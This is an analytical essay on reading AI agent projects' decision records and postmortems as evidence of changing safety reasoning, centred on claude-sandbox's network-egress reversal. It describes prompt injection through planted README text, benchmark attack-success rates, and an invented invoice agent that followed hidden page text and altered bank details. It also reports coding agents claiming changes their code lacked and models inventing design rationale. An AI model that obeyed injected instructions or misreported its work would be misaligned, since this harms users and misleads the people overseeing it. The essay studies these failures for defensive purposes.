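# Design Decision Records as Evidence of How Safety Reasoning Changes in AI Agent Engineering

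## What agent builders write down, and the terms needed to read it

A design decision record is a short, dated document in which a software team describes one choice, the circumstances behind it and the results the team expects. Teams that build AI agents (language models that act through tools, such as by running commands or editing files) publish many of these records, along with design proposals, security policies and incident reports. Because these documents are usually dated and older ones often stay online, a reader can follow how a team's reasoning about safety changed while its product was in use.

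*Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026) is a short example from claude-sandbox, a small open-source project. The software starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a restricted environment that hides the user's passwords and access keys. On 11 May 2026, the maintainers decided not to restrict the agent's outbound network access, which engineers call egress. Claude Code has to reach Anthropic's servers and code-hosting sites, and proposals for a filter kept coming up. The maintainers answered with "an explicit no" and said that anyone who wanted a filter should put it around the whole container in which the tool runs. They accepted that a hijacked session could read the host machine's network addresses and routes, because that was "information disclosure, not credential exfil", where "exfil" means sending stolen data out.

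Five weeks later the maintainers changed the default. claude-sandbox's *Jail Claude’s egress in a per-process netns with a routing allowlist* (2026), dated 17 June, still lets the agent use the public internet but blocks the address ranges that internal networks use. The tool refuses to start if it cannot set up the block. Some users run the agent in laboratories where motion controllers sit on the internal network with their factory passwords. The maintainers wrote that a hostile session reaching such a controller would be "a safety incident, not just an information one". They marked the May record "Superseded in part" and added that its analysis still held. That claim is only partly convincing, because in May they had noted that a session could reach internal services but weighed only the harms of leaked addresses and stolen credentials. They had not written down the assumption that made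 the May design acceptable, which was that nothing on the internal network was dangerous to reach.

A reader can use documents like these to ask what the team tried and then abandoned, what it assumed about threats without saying so, and how its argument that the product was safe enough changed. The team here first allowed open network access by default, then abandoned that default. In May it argued that the agent could not get at the user's credentials; by June the argument also had to cover neighboring machines.

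### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs ordinary software around it that runs its tool calls, stores its context and enforces limits. Engineers call this software the harness, though definitions vary. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, exclude the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the thing the agent works on, such as a codebase. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reserves the word for software with four elements: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, treats the word as a loose working label.

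*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the loop step by step in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

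In each round, the harness sits between the model's output and the user's machine, and someone has to decide what it lets through. Codex, for instance, applied its sandbox only to the command-line tool it supplied. Bolin pointed out that tools a user connected from outside had to enforce their own limits.

Such choices have measurable effects. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models in three harnesses on 128 test cases. Each case was a harmless task with a hostile instruction planted in a file, message or web page that the agent would encounter. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The model finished the ordinary task more than 92% of the time in all three, so the lower attack rates were not simply a result of the agent doing less. Because the experiment compared whole harnesses, it does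 not show which feature made the difference.

The model matters as well. In OpenClaw, attack success rates ranged from 31.2% with one model to 80.9% with another. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) found that, under the Codex harness, two models with identical scores on tests of ordinary competence had attack success rates 39.3 percentage points apart. It also found that weaker models gained little from a change of harness. A good harness does not make up for a model that readily follows hostile instructions. But most teams that build on someone else's model cannot retrain it, and the harness is the part they control. They use that control very differently. Among the 70 public agent projects Hu examined, 17% ran tools on the host machine with no isolation, and 40% kept no record of security events.

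### Five terms

Gertler and colleagues illustrate the two most common controls with an agent that does research in a web browser. The agent may search and read without asking, but it must show the user an approval prompt before it signs in to a site, uploads a file or submits a form. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse a single action. The agent also runs in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, write or reach. This sandbox confines the agent to a project folder and certain sites, and prevents it from executing files it has downloaded.

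Sandboxes and approval rules fail in different ways. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete everything in the project folder if no rule requires approval for deletions. Even the strictest approval rule doesn't help once a program has broken out of the sandbox. Many products therefore use both. OpenAI's Codex, for example, works without interruption inside the sandbox and requires approval when a task needs to go beyond it.

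Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, describes an agent that fetches a code repository's introductory README file, in which someone has planted instructions. Malware checks on the connector that fetches the file don't prevent this, because the harness adds the file's text to the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to determine which instructions to follow.

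An allowlist is a list of commands or destinations that the harness allows without further checks. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The type of entry on an allowlist matters. Claude-sandbox could not use a list of site names because its users' laboratory devices have only numeric addresses.

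A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what route, and which parties the designers trust. In the one-paragraph threat model in claude-sandbox's *A credential-isolation tool, not a general-purpose sandbox* (2026), the adversary is a hostile prompt, file or tool result that takes over Claude Code and tries to steal credentials, control the user's code editor or gain wider privileges. The model excludes attacks on the core of the operating system, a person who already controls the machine, and the files in the agent's working folder, which the agent must read to do its job. The maintainers call these gaps "documented non-goals, not bugs". Such exclusions deserve as much attention as the listed threats, because they show which risks a team has left to somebody else.

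### The kinds of document

| Document | Usual author | When written | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Developers who made the choice | Around the time of the choice | Later developers on the project |
| Proposal for comment | Anyone who wants a change | Before adoption | Those who decide, and those who must implement the result |
| Security policy | Maintainers or the vendor | In advance, with revisions | People who report vulnerabilities, and users |
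| Engineering retrospective | The vendor's engineers | Months or years into a product's life | Other engineers and customers |
| Postmortem | The team responsible for the system | After an incident | Affected users, and the team itself |

Michael Nygard gave the decision record its usual form in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He wanted to help developers who join a project, meet a puzzling decision and can only accept or change it blindly. The record explains the reasons for a decision in one or two pages. It has a short title and a context section that describes the forces at play, including political ones, in neutral language. The decision follows in full sentences that begin "We will". The status is "proposed" or "accepted", and may later become "deprecated" or "superseded". The consequences section lists all the effects the team expects, including unwanted ones.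 Engineers often call this document an architecture decision record, or ADR.

When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it superseded, with a pointer to the replacement. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a restatement of the format on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, sets stricter rules. A team should never reopen an accepted record, and should list the serious alternatives and its degree of confidence. The intended readers are mostly insiders. GitHub's *Why Write ADRs* lists the writer's future self, current colleagues and future colleagues. The claude-sandbox record *Record architecture decisions* (2026) is written for a future reader, "human or agent". The maintainers dated that founding record 14 June, a month after the decision on network access, which is one reason to treat the dates in such a series with some care.

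The following pair of records is invented. It concerns an agent that processes a company's invoices.

> **Record 3: Let the agent open links in supplier email**
>
> Date: 2 March
>
> Status: Superseded by record 9
>
> Context: A third of our suppliers send a link instead of an attachment. Staff spend an hour a day opening these links.
>
> Decision: We will let the agent open any link that arrives in the invoices mailbox.
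>
> Consequences: Staff save an hour a day. The agent will sometimes load a page that is not an invoice and skip it.

> **Record 9: Open links only to known supplier sites**
>
> Date: 20 April
>
> Status: Accepted. Supersedes record 3
>
> Context: Last week the agent opened a page with hidden text that told it to change a supplier's bank details. It made the change. An accountant noticed before we paid.
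>
> Decision: We will keep an allowlist of supplier sites. The agent must ask a member of staff before it opens a link to any other site.
>
> Consequences: Each new supplier requires one approval. If somebody breaks into a listed site, the same attack will work.

In March the team assumed that reading the wrong page would only waste time. Its decision depended on every page being harmless to read, although anyone could send a link to the mailbox, and that assumption became visible only in April. The team was more open about the remaining risks in the April record, but in neither record did it explain why an agent that reads invoices can change bank details. Such gaps are easier to find when the old record is available for comparison.

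A proposal for comment lets people object to a design before anyone adopts it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) in July 2025, inspired by the proposal systems of Python and Rust. Under the protocol's later rules, a proposal needs a sponsor, a working prototype and the votes of more than half the core maintainers. Its author must record the alternatives considered and the objections raised, and must state the security implications even when there are none. These proposals are more useful to a historian than most decision records because they should also include the arguments that lost. Final proposals are not updated, and the current standard takes precedence where the two differ, so an old proposal is a poor guide to how the protocol works now.

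A security policy describes how outsiders can report a vulnerability and, often, what the maintainers will count as one. It can therefore contain a threat model without using that term. If the maintainers reject reports about some kind of attack, they have decided that someone else will deal with that attack.

Postmortems and retrospectives are both written after the events they describe. A postmortem covers one incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards, while a retrospective may cover years of work. Anthropic's article spans three products and has several sections headed "Risk we missed". Its readers include people deciding whether to rely on those products. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed it, remarking that sandboxing products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

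Agent builders leave much of their reasoning out of formal design documents. Bolin, for example, directs readers who want the finer details of Codex's design to GitHub issues and pull requests, where developers discuss bug reports and proposed code changes.

### Reading an engineering document as a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It breaks one main claim into narrower ones and ties each to evidence, so a reviewer can see which claims would fail if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

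The documents that agent builders publish in the ordinary course of work contain arguments that a reader can break down in the same way as a formal safety case, though they rarely define "safe enough" or list every claim that would have to hold. In claude-sandbox's June record, the claim is that a hijacked session cannot reach internal machines other than those on a short list. As evidence, the maintainers report that they tried from inside the sandbox to delete the network block, route around it and create a new network device, and that all three attempts failed. They state one assumption, which is that programs cannot escape the sandbox. A program that did could reconfigure the network. The evidence was incomplete because the self-test that users can run did not yet check for the block. The launcher would stop if it could not put the block in place, but users still had to largely trust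 that it was working on their own machines.

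## How complete and how truthful decision records are

The claude-sandbox maintainers recorded a decision, replaced part of it five weeks later and kept both documents. Few projects document their decisions so clearly. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub for repositories (a project's files together with their history) that contained decision records. They found that the practice was still uncommon, though more projects adopted it every year. Software Competence Center Hagenberg's *ADR Study Dataset* covers the 921 repositories they analyzed. About half held only one to five records, which Buchgeher and colleagues took as a sign that teams had tried the practice without committing to it. In projects that used records more systematically, two or more people usually wrote them over a longer period.

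*Context Matters* (2026), a paper on generating records with AI, describes this result as "a high rate of abandonment after an initial pilot phase". The count doesn't support a claim that strong, because a small project may face only four or five decisions that deserve a record. Either way, a reader who finds no record on some question learns very little, because most projects leave most questions unrecorded.

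In *Architecture Decision Records*, Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) studied 921 repositories, almost certainly the same ones used in earlier studies, so their sample isn't independent. They counted 5,800 records, an average of about six per repository. About 63% already had the status "accepted" or an equivalent when they first appeared. Santana Junior and colleagues conclude that these teams bypassed the deliberation a record should capture. That may be too harsh, since a team can debate a draft in a meeting or code review and add the file once everyone agrees. But the file then records the decision without the debate, and the date it first appeared doesn't show when the team decided.

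Researchers who compared decision records with measures of project quality, such as the time taken to resolve issues, found mostly small correlations. Well-kept records are therefore weak evidence that a product is well built. The original case for the format rested on little more than favorable impressions. When Cognitect published it in November 2011, the company had been using it since August with six to ten developers, all of whom said they appreciated the context the records provided.

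### Premises that records leave out

Even a long series of decision records can omit what a decision depends on. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) measures one form of this omission. In its example, the team behind Content Publisher, a British government publishing tool, decided in its ninth record to save every edition and revision of a document in the application's own database. That decision depends on the team's choice, in the second record, of a local data store that synchronizes with a central service, but the ninth record doesn't refer to the second. If the team reversed the earlier choice, anyone searching for references to it would miss the later decision.

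Sandulu and colleagues call an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing the earlier decision would force a review of the later one. A premise is stated if the later record refers to it by number, title or content; otherwise, it is implicit.

The study collected 1,060 decision records from 36 repositories on Buchgeher and colleagues' list, as they stood on 31 October 2026. It then paired 60 of the records with up to 40 earlier ones each from the same project, giving 1,529 pairs. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged every pair independently, and a premise counted only if both found it. Both models found 61 premises. They gave matching labels of stated or implicit to 58 of these, and 16 of the 58 (28%) were implicit.

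A person who could not see the models' tags judged whether 32 of the premises were stated or implicit, and agreed with the models on 30. No independent human tested whether the premises were real. The implicit premises were also less stable than the stated ones. When the researchers removed one worked example from the instructions and repeated the labeling, four of the 16 implicit premises dropped out and no stated ones did.

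Other features of the design probably made the share of implicit premises too low. The models had instructions to leave out doubtful cases. Also, 40 of the 60 chosen records cited an earlier record that they mentioned or depended on, compared with 156 of the 1,060 in the whole collection. A sample with fewer such citations would probably have had a larger share.

The researchers next masked the record numbers and tested whether software could recover the premises. The simplest method, word overlap, proposed an earlier record if more than about 86% of the words in its title occurred in the later record. The language models saw the later record along with the title and opening lines of each earlier decision. In the table, precision is the share of a system's proposals that were correct, and recall is the share of all premises that it found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision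 + recall). "With reasoning" means the model worked through intermediate steps before answering.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of the 16 implicit premises found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.491 | 0.443 | 0.466 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.683 | 0.847 | 0.756 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 0.620 | 0.951 | 0.750 | 93.8% |
| Gemma4-26B with reasoning | 0.783 | 0.809 | 0.796 | 66.7% |
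| GLM-5.3 with reasoning | 0.738 | 0.874 | 0.799 | 89.6% |

The researchers added Gemma4-26B and GLM-5.3 after the planned comparisons, and neither scored significantly higher than Qwen3.8-27B. The models did best relative to word overlap when the later record shared few words with the title. For 11 premises, fewer than half the words in the title appeared in the later record. Word overlap found none of these, and Qwen3.8-27B found about eight.

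Reasoning helped less than it appears to in the last column. It led Qwen3.8-27B to make more proposals, and when the researchers allowed the word-overlap method the same increase in proposals, that method's recall of implicit premises rose 69% as much as Qwen3.8-27B's. Without reasoning, about a third of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals were wrong, usually because the two records shared a topic but neither depended on the other. A model can therefore give a reader a list of candidates, but someone still has to check each one.

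Sandulu and colleagues also looked for stale dependents, which are accepted records that rest on a decision the team has since replaced. They found two or three stale dependents of the 66 superseded records. An explicit link revealed one, both labeling models identified another, and only one model flagged the third. The low number may mean that reversals rarely leave dependent decisions out of date. It may also reflect a narrow search, because the models looked for unlinked dependents of only 30 of the 66 and ignored any written after the replacement.

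For the study of threat assumptions, the definition of a premise matters more than the sample size. Sandulu and colleagues count a premise only if it is another record in the same project. Claude-sandbox's assumption in May that nothing on the internal network was dangerous to reach would not count, because nobody had recorded it. The 28% therefore does not estimate how often teams leave safety assumptions unstated. Sandulu and colleagues also do not report whether any of the 36 projects builds AI agents. The repositories come from a list published in 2023, so few are likely to have started as agent projects.

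### How records mislead

Engineers have long had a respectable argument for tidying their reasoning afterwards. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, hold that nobody designs software by deriving it step by step from requirements, because customers don't fully know what they want, programmers learn facts during the work that force them to backtrack, and some designers want to try out a favorite idea. They still advise teams to write the documents that a rational process would have produced, and to revise every affected document after a change so that the new design appears to have been the plan all along. They compare this with mathematics, where mathematicians publish a clean proof and leave out how they found it, because readers care about the theorem.

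Historians care how a team reached its design, and documents maintained this way would hide every reversal. Parnas and Clements partly answer this objection, since their policy was to record each alternative they considered and why they considered and rejected it. Decision records go further because a team that follows the format leaves the old decision in place. Tidied reasoning also has some value as evidence. A team may have arrived at a design by accident, but the reasons it later publishes are the ones it is prepared to defend, and anyone can test them against the product.

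Hindsight can distort incident accounts. After an accident, the team knows which of many warnings mattered, and it can describe the cause as more obvious than it was or stress how unforeseeable it was. Long familiarity with a system causes a related problem that Parnas and Clements call myopia. People who write documentation near the end of a project take its major decisions for granted and record the small details they expect to forget. A postmortem by the same people can explain a faulty command precisely but omit the assumption that made the command dangerous. Logs and code can still support the postmortem's account of how the failure unfolded, but its account of what the team believed before the failure needs support from something written at the time.

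Companies also have reasons to edit their records. A lawyer may remove a sentence that a plaintiff could quote, and a marketing department may prefer to open with the fix. Outsiders rarely see the earlier draft, so they can't measure the effect. They can give more weight to statements that go against the company's interests, and to claims that anyone can verify, such as a default setting in released software. Even admissions need some discounting. Anthropic's sections headed "Risk we missed" describe failures, but they also led Willison to praise the company for its openness. A company also risks less by admitting a fault it has fixed than by admitting one that remains.

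The largest gap is the decisions that nobody wrote up. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing design knowledge in the history of the code, points out that decision records cover choices such as which database to use but seldom explain why a function handles errors as it does. These smaller decisions are far more numerous, and teams lose them most often. Some of them matter for safety. A few lines of code may determine whether a harness stops or carries on when a protective check fails. Claude-sandbox's maintainers recorded their choice to make it stop, but many teams would have treated that choice as a detail not worth recording.

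When AI writes the code, there may be no human decision to record. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studied 180 programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. It counted a choice as an implicit assumption if the instructions did not state it, the generated code relied on it, and another reasonable choice would have changed the program's behavior. Every task yielded at least two, and the average was 3.8. For example, a model asked for a login system might store passwords with MD5, an outdated and weak method, although the request did not mention storage. The average applies to vague requests for short programs and would presumably be lower for careful specifications.

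A reader can inspect a design and show that it depends on something its decision record does not mention, but the omission does not prove that nobody on the team thought of it.

### Checking a record against commits, issues and code

Most teams also leave issues, pull requests and commits (saved sets of code changes, each with a short message) that can confirm or contradict a decision record. People write these mostly to get the day's work done, not to explain the project to future readers. A decision record written months later has to be consistent with all of them, so a false account is harder to sustain.

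Commits help date design decisions. *Lore* notes that a commit is immutable and tied to the code it changes. In Git, altering an old commit also changes the identifiers of all later ones, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect the alteration. But a team can rewrite its history before it publishes anything, and the date on a commit comes from the author's computer. Released code is the best check on whether a control exists and is on by default, though it seldom shows the reason for either.

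In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied where developers record their reasons for code changes. They took 63 commits from five well-known Java projects, gathered the related issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments, and labeled every sentence that expressed part of the reasoning. The material contained the goal of the change for 61 commits but the need behind it for only 34. Developers discussed alternatives for nine commits, only in issues, pull requests and code reviews, never in the commit message. The researchers found no sentences about constraints on the solution.

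One commit in OkHttp, a library for network requests, shows why a reader has to look in several places for the reasons behind a decision. A developer wrote in the commit message that the project was dropping support for ALPN, which a program uses to tell a server which protocols it can use, but gave no reason. In the linked issues, developers explained that a fault in Android 4.4 could crash programs that used the feature, and discussed workarounds.

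These were ordinary changes made up to 2021, and Sun and colleagues excluded the largest ones. Major design decisions may attract more discussion, but the counts still suggest that the lack of a recorded alternative is weak evidence that a team considered only one design. They also show the value of a good decision record, which preserves rejected options that are hard to recover from anywhere else. A record may be brief because the team followed the recommendation in *Architecture Decision Record* to summarize any advice it received and keep the full version separately.

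### Records drafted by AI

Language models now write many decision records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and academics at a conference in Germany in July 2026. Several participants described documenting decisions as a routine use of AI, and it was among the least controversial uses. The group strongly agreed that people should still make the architectural decisions, answer for them and write the rules that constrain AI agents. One participant's organization keeps such rules in a document that "only humans can touch".

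AI drafting would do little damage to the evidence if people made the decisions and the model only worded them, but the discussion gave reasons to doubt that practice matches that division of labor. One participant used the term "cognitive debt" for the understanding people lose when a model does work they once thought through themselves. Van Heesch and colleagues also describe "fly-by approval", in which agents request confirmation so often that people consent without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie notices. A human approval on an AI-written record may then show only that someone clicked a button. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. Their participants were volunteers at a single conference, and 12 of the 18 who completed a questionnaire held academic posts.

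Coding agents usually describe their code changes accurately. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 1.7% as having descriptions that matched the code poorly. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In the cases the researchers classified by hand, the most common fault was claiming changes that were not in the code. Their automatic score caught only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample, so 1.7% is probably too low. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were at least as similar to the accompanying code changes as descriptions written by people. Both results concern descriptions of what the code does, which a reader can check against the code itself.

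The reason for a decision is harder to check, and a model can easily invent one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, had five models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation produce reasons for 100 real architecture decisions and compared them with human experts' reasons. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts'. Most of the others were helpful, and fewer than 4% were potentially misleading. An extra sound argument is useful to an engineer weighing a design, but in a historical source it credits the team with a thought that nobody may have had. Stronger models would argue better, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because code alone often doesn't contain the reason for a choice and a more convincing invention is harder to notice.

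*Architecture Decision Records with Codex CLI*, a practitioner's blog post, shows how made-up reasons could enter a project's history. It offers a prompt that has OpenAI's Codex scan a repository for undocumented decisions and write a record for each, continuing the existing numbering. The post warns that these records "may fabricate the why" and tells teams to check them against what they know. It also recommends a section in each record that names the model, summarizes the prompt and describes any human review. Without that section, a later reader could easily mistake a reason Codex made up for the team's own.

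A model's explanation of a decision is better supported when it draws on the original discussion. Sun and colleagues built a tool that extracts reasoning from issues, pull requests and other material and summarizes it. The tool found 93% of the relevant sentences, though only about half of those it picked were relevant, and evaluators rated its summaries as accurate. Readers can compare the summaries with the sources and trace a reason back to the person who gave it.

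Even when a model drafts a decision record, a named reviewer's objection that led to a design change is good evidence of human reasoning, as is a person's correction to the draft. So is a decision to give something up, such as withdrawing a feature or delaying a release, because it shows what the team took seriously, whoever wrote the explanation. None of this evidence is certain, since people also use AI to write review comments. An AI-drafted record that a team published and acted on is still evidence of the position the team adopted, but much weaker evidence of how the team reached it.

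The intended reader of decision records has also changed. One participant in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion valued the records because agents don't remember earlier sessions but can consult them. A record written for that purpose is partly an instruction, so its author may state a rule more firmly than the team believed it, to stop an agent from reopening the question.

### Rules for reading the documents

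A reader should first separate what a team wrote before an outcome from what it wrote after. The date at the top of a document is not enough, because someone may have added the document late or edited it since. A public repository history can show when each passage appeared. Passages written before the outcome are evidence of what the team expected and which dangers it had in mind. Those written afterward are good evidence of what the team changed and how it chose to explain the change, but their claims about what the team believed earlier need support from records made at the time.

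How far an account can be trusted also depends on who gains if others accept it. A vendor gains from the impression that it has dealt with a problem. Maintainers who classify an attack as outside their threat model have fewer reports to handle. Outside critics can gain too, because a security researcher's reputation grows with the severity of the flaw. An interest doesn't make a statement false, but it means the statement needs more independent support.

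In the claude-sandbox case, the May record is good evidence of which harms the maintainers had considered, because they wrote it before they changed the default. Their June statement that the May analysis still held deserves less weight, because they were defending their own work. Their admission about laboratory equipment in the same June record is more credible, because it reflects poorly on the earlier design and is consistent with the restriction they added to the software.

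## Agent projects that keep formal decision records

The claude-sandbox maintainers list 15 numbered records in their index, *Architectural Decision Records*, and say they wrote them "in the threat model's own terms". In a typical record, they describe a way a hijacked Claude Code session could do harm, the measure that blocks it and the drawback for the user.

Besides the late date on the founding record, the series has records that mention events later than their own dates. A record dated 10 May mentions the network change of June, and one dated 11 May refers to a decision of 29 May. The May record on claude-sandbox's network access cites issue 33 on GitHub. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and pull request 32 belongs to a change that the maintainers dated 29 May, so they probably added the reference to issue 33 in late May or June. The record's date is probably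 the date of the decision. The text was apparently written before the June reversal, because the June record quotes it, but it may have been written only days before.

### Credentials, files and the network in claude-sandbox

In claude-sandbox's second record, the maintainers chose to promise that it would isolate credentials. They rejected the broader description "a sandbox that contains arbitrary code" as tempting but wrong, because their isolation software could not deliver that much and the promise would have attracted bug reports about threats they had never claimed to stop. They matched each defense to a route they had observed, such as environment variables, settings files or connections to the code editor. This makes the promise easy to check, but a list of observed routes leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet. The maintainers accept this limitation in claude-sandbox's *Threat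 model*, where they write that the design "does not chase hypothetical attacks".

The claude-sandbox maintainers were more cautious about files. *Isolate with bwrap* (2026) describes how the launcher covers the user's home directory with an empty temporary one, then reattaches a short list of folders that hold Claude Code's own settings and login, caches, program data, and the settings of the GitHub and GitLab command-line clients. The maintainers rejected a list of folders to hide because it fails whenever someone installs a new program that stores a password in a new place. Their design hides the new folder from the start. They accepted one exception for the program-data folder, which is visible as a whole because it mostly contains plug-ins, so a program that wrongly stores a password there exposes it.

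The May advice to put any network filter around the whole container looks weaker in light of the June record. Claude-sandbox is meant for people who run containers without administrator rights, and according to the June record, these users cannot configure the host's firewall. A filter around the container could also have interfered with the ordinary programs inside it that communicate with laboratory equipment. The May design therefore relied on users or an administrator to add a filter that users could not easily set up themselves.

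To enforce the June block, the launcher gives Claude Code its own network connection and blocks internal addresses. Before starting Claude Code, it reopens the gateway to the internet, the servers that look up site names, and any devices the user has listed. The maintainers considered blocking every internal address, but some laboratories have internal name servers, and the agent there could not have looked up any site. They also rejected a proxy set through an environment variable, because a hostile program could unset the variable. The launch stops if the block fails but continues if an exception fails, because a failed exception only cuts the agent off from one address. The drawback for users is that Claude Code can no longer discover laboratory devices automatically.

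In the May record, the maintainers wrote that any later network restriction would be "a layered addition" and would not reverse their decision. They quoted that sentence in June. Its wording let them formally keep their old reasoning, although the change was a reversal for users who accepted the defaults.

Under claude-sandbox's "credential isolation", the agent still gets the credentials it needs for its work, including the access tokens Claude Code uses to push code to GitHub or GitLab. A hijacked session can still send data to any public site, so it could read a token and send it out, or use it to push malicious code. *Scope credentials to the container; re-paste PATs on every rebuild* (2026) records the maintainers' decision not to store these tokens where several containers could share them. This limits how many repositories one hijacked session can reach, but users must paste the tokens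 in again after each rebuild. The maintainers call the tokens the tool's weakest point and advise users to create tokens that cover one repository and expire within 30 days. Users who don't need to push code can turn the access off.

Two claude-sandbox records describe designs that the maintainers dropped. The tool at first read its settings from a file in the project folder, where the agent could edit it, so the design depended on the agent never changing its own restrictions. A hijacked session could have added a line that made the whole disk writable the next time the user started Claude Code. *Treat the read-write workspace as untrusted* (2026) moves the file to a system folder outside the agent's reach. The maintainers had also masked the host's Git settings with an empty file, which broke some development tools. According to *Redirect git to a curated gitconfig rather than masking the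 host's* (2026), the mask added no protection beyond an existing redirect, so they removed it.

The maintainers also turned these decisions into instructions for coding agents that edit the project, including a list of changes to refuse, such as moving the settings back into the project folder. These instructions protect a decision from an agent that doesn't know the reason for it, but they can also keep a bad decision in place. Davidson's *Coding agents love decision records* describes an agent that added a layer of code to comply with an outdated record and did not point out the conflict. If an agent had treated the May record on the network as a rule, it might have opposed the June improvement.

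### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of components that check agents' actions against policies, give agents identities and log what they do. In June 2026, the toolkit's index of decision records listed 19 accepted records, 10 proposed ones and none that were superseded or deprecated. This is unremarkable for a young series, since superseded records were also rare in Sandulu and colleagues' collection.

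The toolkit's developers define "accepted" as implemented, so the index shows which protections existed and which were still plans. For example, tamper-evident logs were accepted, while storing keys in secure hardware was only proposed. Other projects use the status differently. Apache Magpie marks its proposal on isolating coding agents as implemented but warns that network control on macOS still has a known gap.

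Several accepted decisions concern what happens when an agent attempts something it should not do. Record 4 requires deterministic policy evaluation, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. It keeps language models out of the enforcement step, so an attacker cannot get an action approved by manipulating a model. The drawback is that fixed rules can only catch what someone thought to include. Record 13 makes the toolkit "fail closed", meaning that it blocks the action if the check itself hits an error. Record 14 prevents a lower-level policy from removing a prohibition set by the policy above it.

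Under Record 2, agents are sorted into four "execution rings", or levels of privilege. The default level runs in a sandbox, and agents can be temporarily promoted to a higher one, so much depends on how the toolkit grants promotions.

A first-time contributor, rinadavidyuk826-sudo, added the project's first four records through a pull request on 26 March 2026, titled *docs: add architecture decision records*. The contributor wrote that the records documented decisions "already reflected in the repository docs". The records are therefore reconstructions, apparently by someone who had not taken part in the decisions.

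Two automated reviewers examined the records. A security scanner rated the change low-risk in all eight of its categories, largely because it contained no code, but also listed the records as a strength of the toolkit. It described the exclusion of language models from enforcement as "a strong safeguard", although the pull request showed only a written description of that rule. An AI code reviewer found no critical problems and approved the records, but suggested adding a section on security implications to the template and linking each record to the code that implements it.

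Neither reviewer asked when the team had made the decisions or whether the stated reasons were the ones it had acted on. A maintainer, Imran Siddique, then approved the text in one line, calling it "great governance practice", and moved it to a new pull request to resolve a conflict with another change. Siddique's approval is better evidence than the automated approvals because a maintainer could have spotted a false reason. But the exchange contains no correction or question that would show how closely anyone checked.

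### Reversals at PitCrew and Headjack

PitCrew runs jobs for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, in containers that it destroys after each job. Although it is not an AI agent, its records are useful here because agent builders also have to decide how much of a host machine to expose to code in a container, and because PitCrew keeps its old and new decisions on this side by side.

PitCrew's manager program starts and removes job containers through the Docker socket, which gives whoever can use it control of the host. The jobs never get access to the socket. Some of them need to build container images, so PitCrew's *ADR-0004* lets them contact a separate build service, BuildKit, with certificates to identify both sides. PitCrew's *ADR-0005* later replaced the rule about where BuildKit could run. Neither record is dated.

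| | Record 4 | Record 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where BuildKit may run | On a dedicated host or virtual machine if it needs host-level privilege | On the same host as other jobs, without administrator privileges |
| What protects other jobs | A separate machine | A Linux feature that maps BuildKit to an ordinary user, and no access to the Docker socket |
| Main cost | Extra hardware or a virtual machine | Three of Docker's usual security restrictions turned off for BuildKit |

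The old rule was changed because it made image building unavailable on existing machines that also ran other jobs. Record 4's alternatives included giving jobs the Docker socket, offering a general remote Docker service and adding a new system of virtual machines, but not running BuildKit without administrator privileges. The new record adds that option and rejects running a privileged BuildKit on a shared host, because an attacker who took it over could affect unrelated jobs.

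The argument against the old rule is weaker. PitCrew rejected a dedicated machine partly because it would not improve "the worker's credential isolation", but the main benefit of a separate machine was to protect everything else if someone broke out of BuildKit. The new design may also require operators on recent versions of Ubuntu to turn off a kernel restriction for the whole machine. PitCrew mentions this under "Assumptions" but does not list it as a negative consequence.

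A separate section for assumptions still improves on the usual format. PitCrew also states there that only trusted jobs may use the image builder. A similar section in claude-sandbox's May record might have led someone to ask what was on the internal network.

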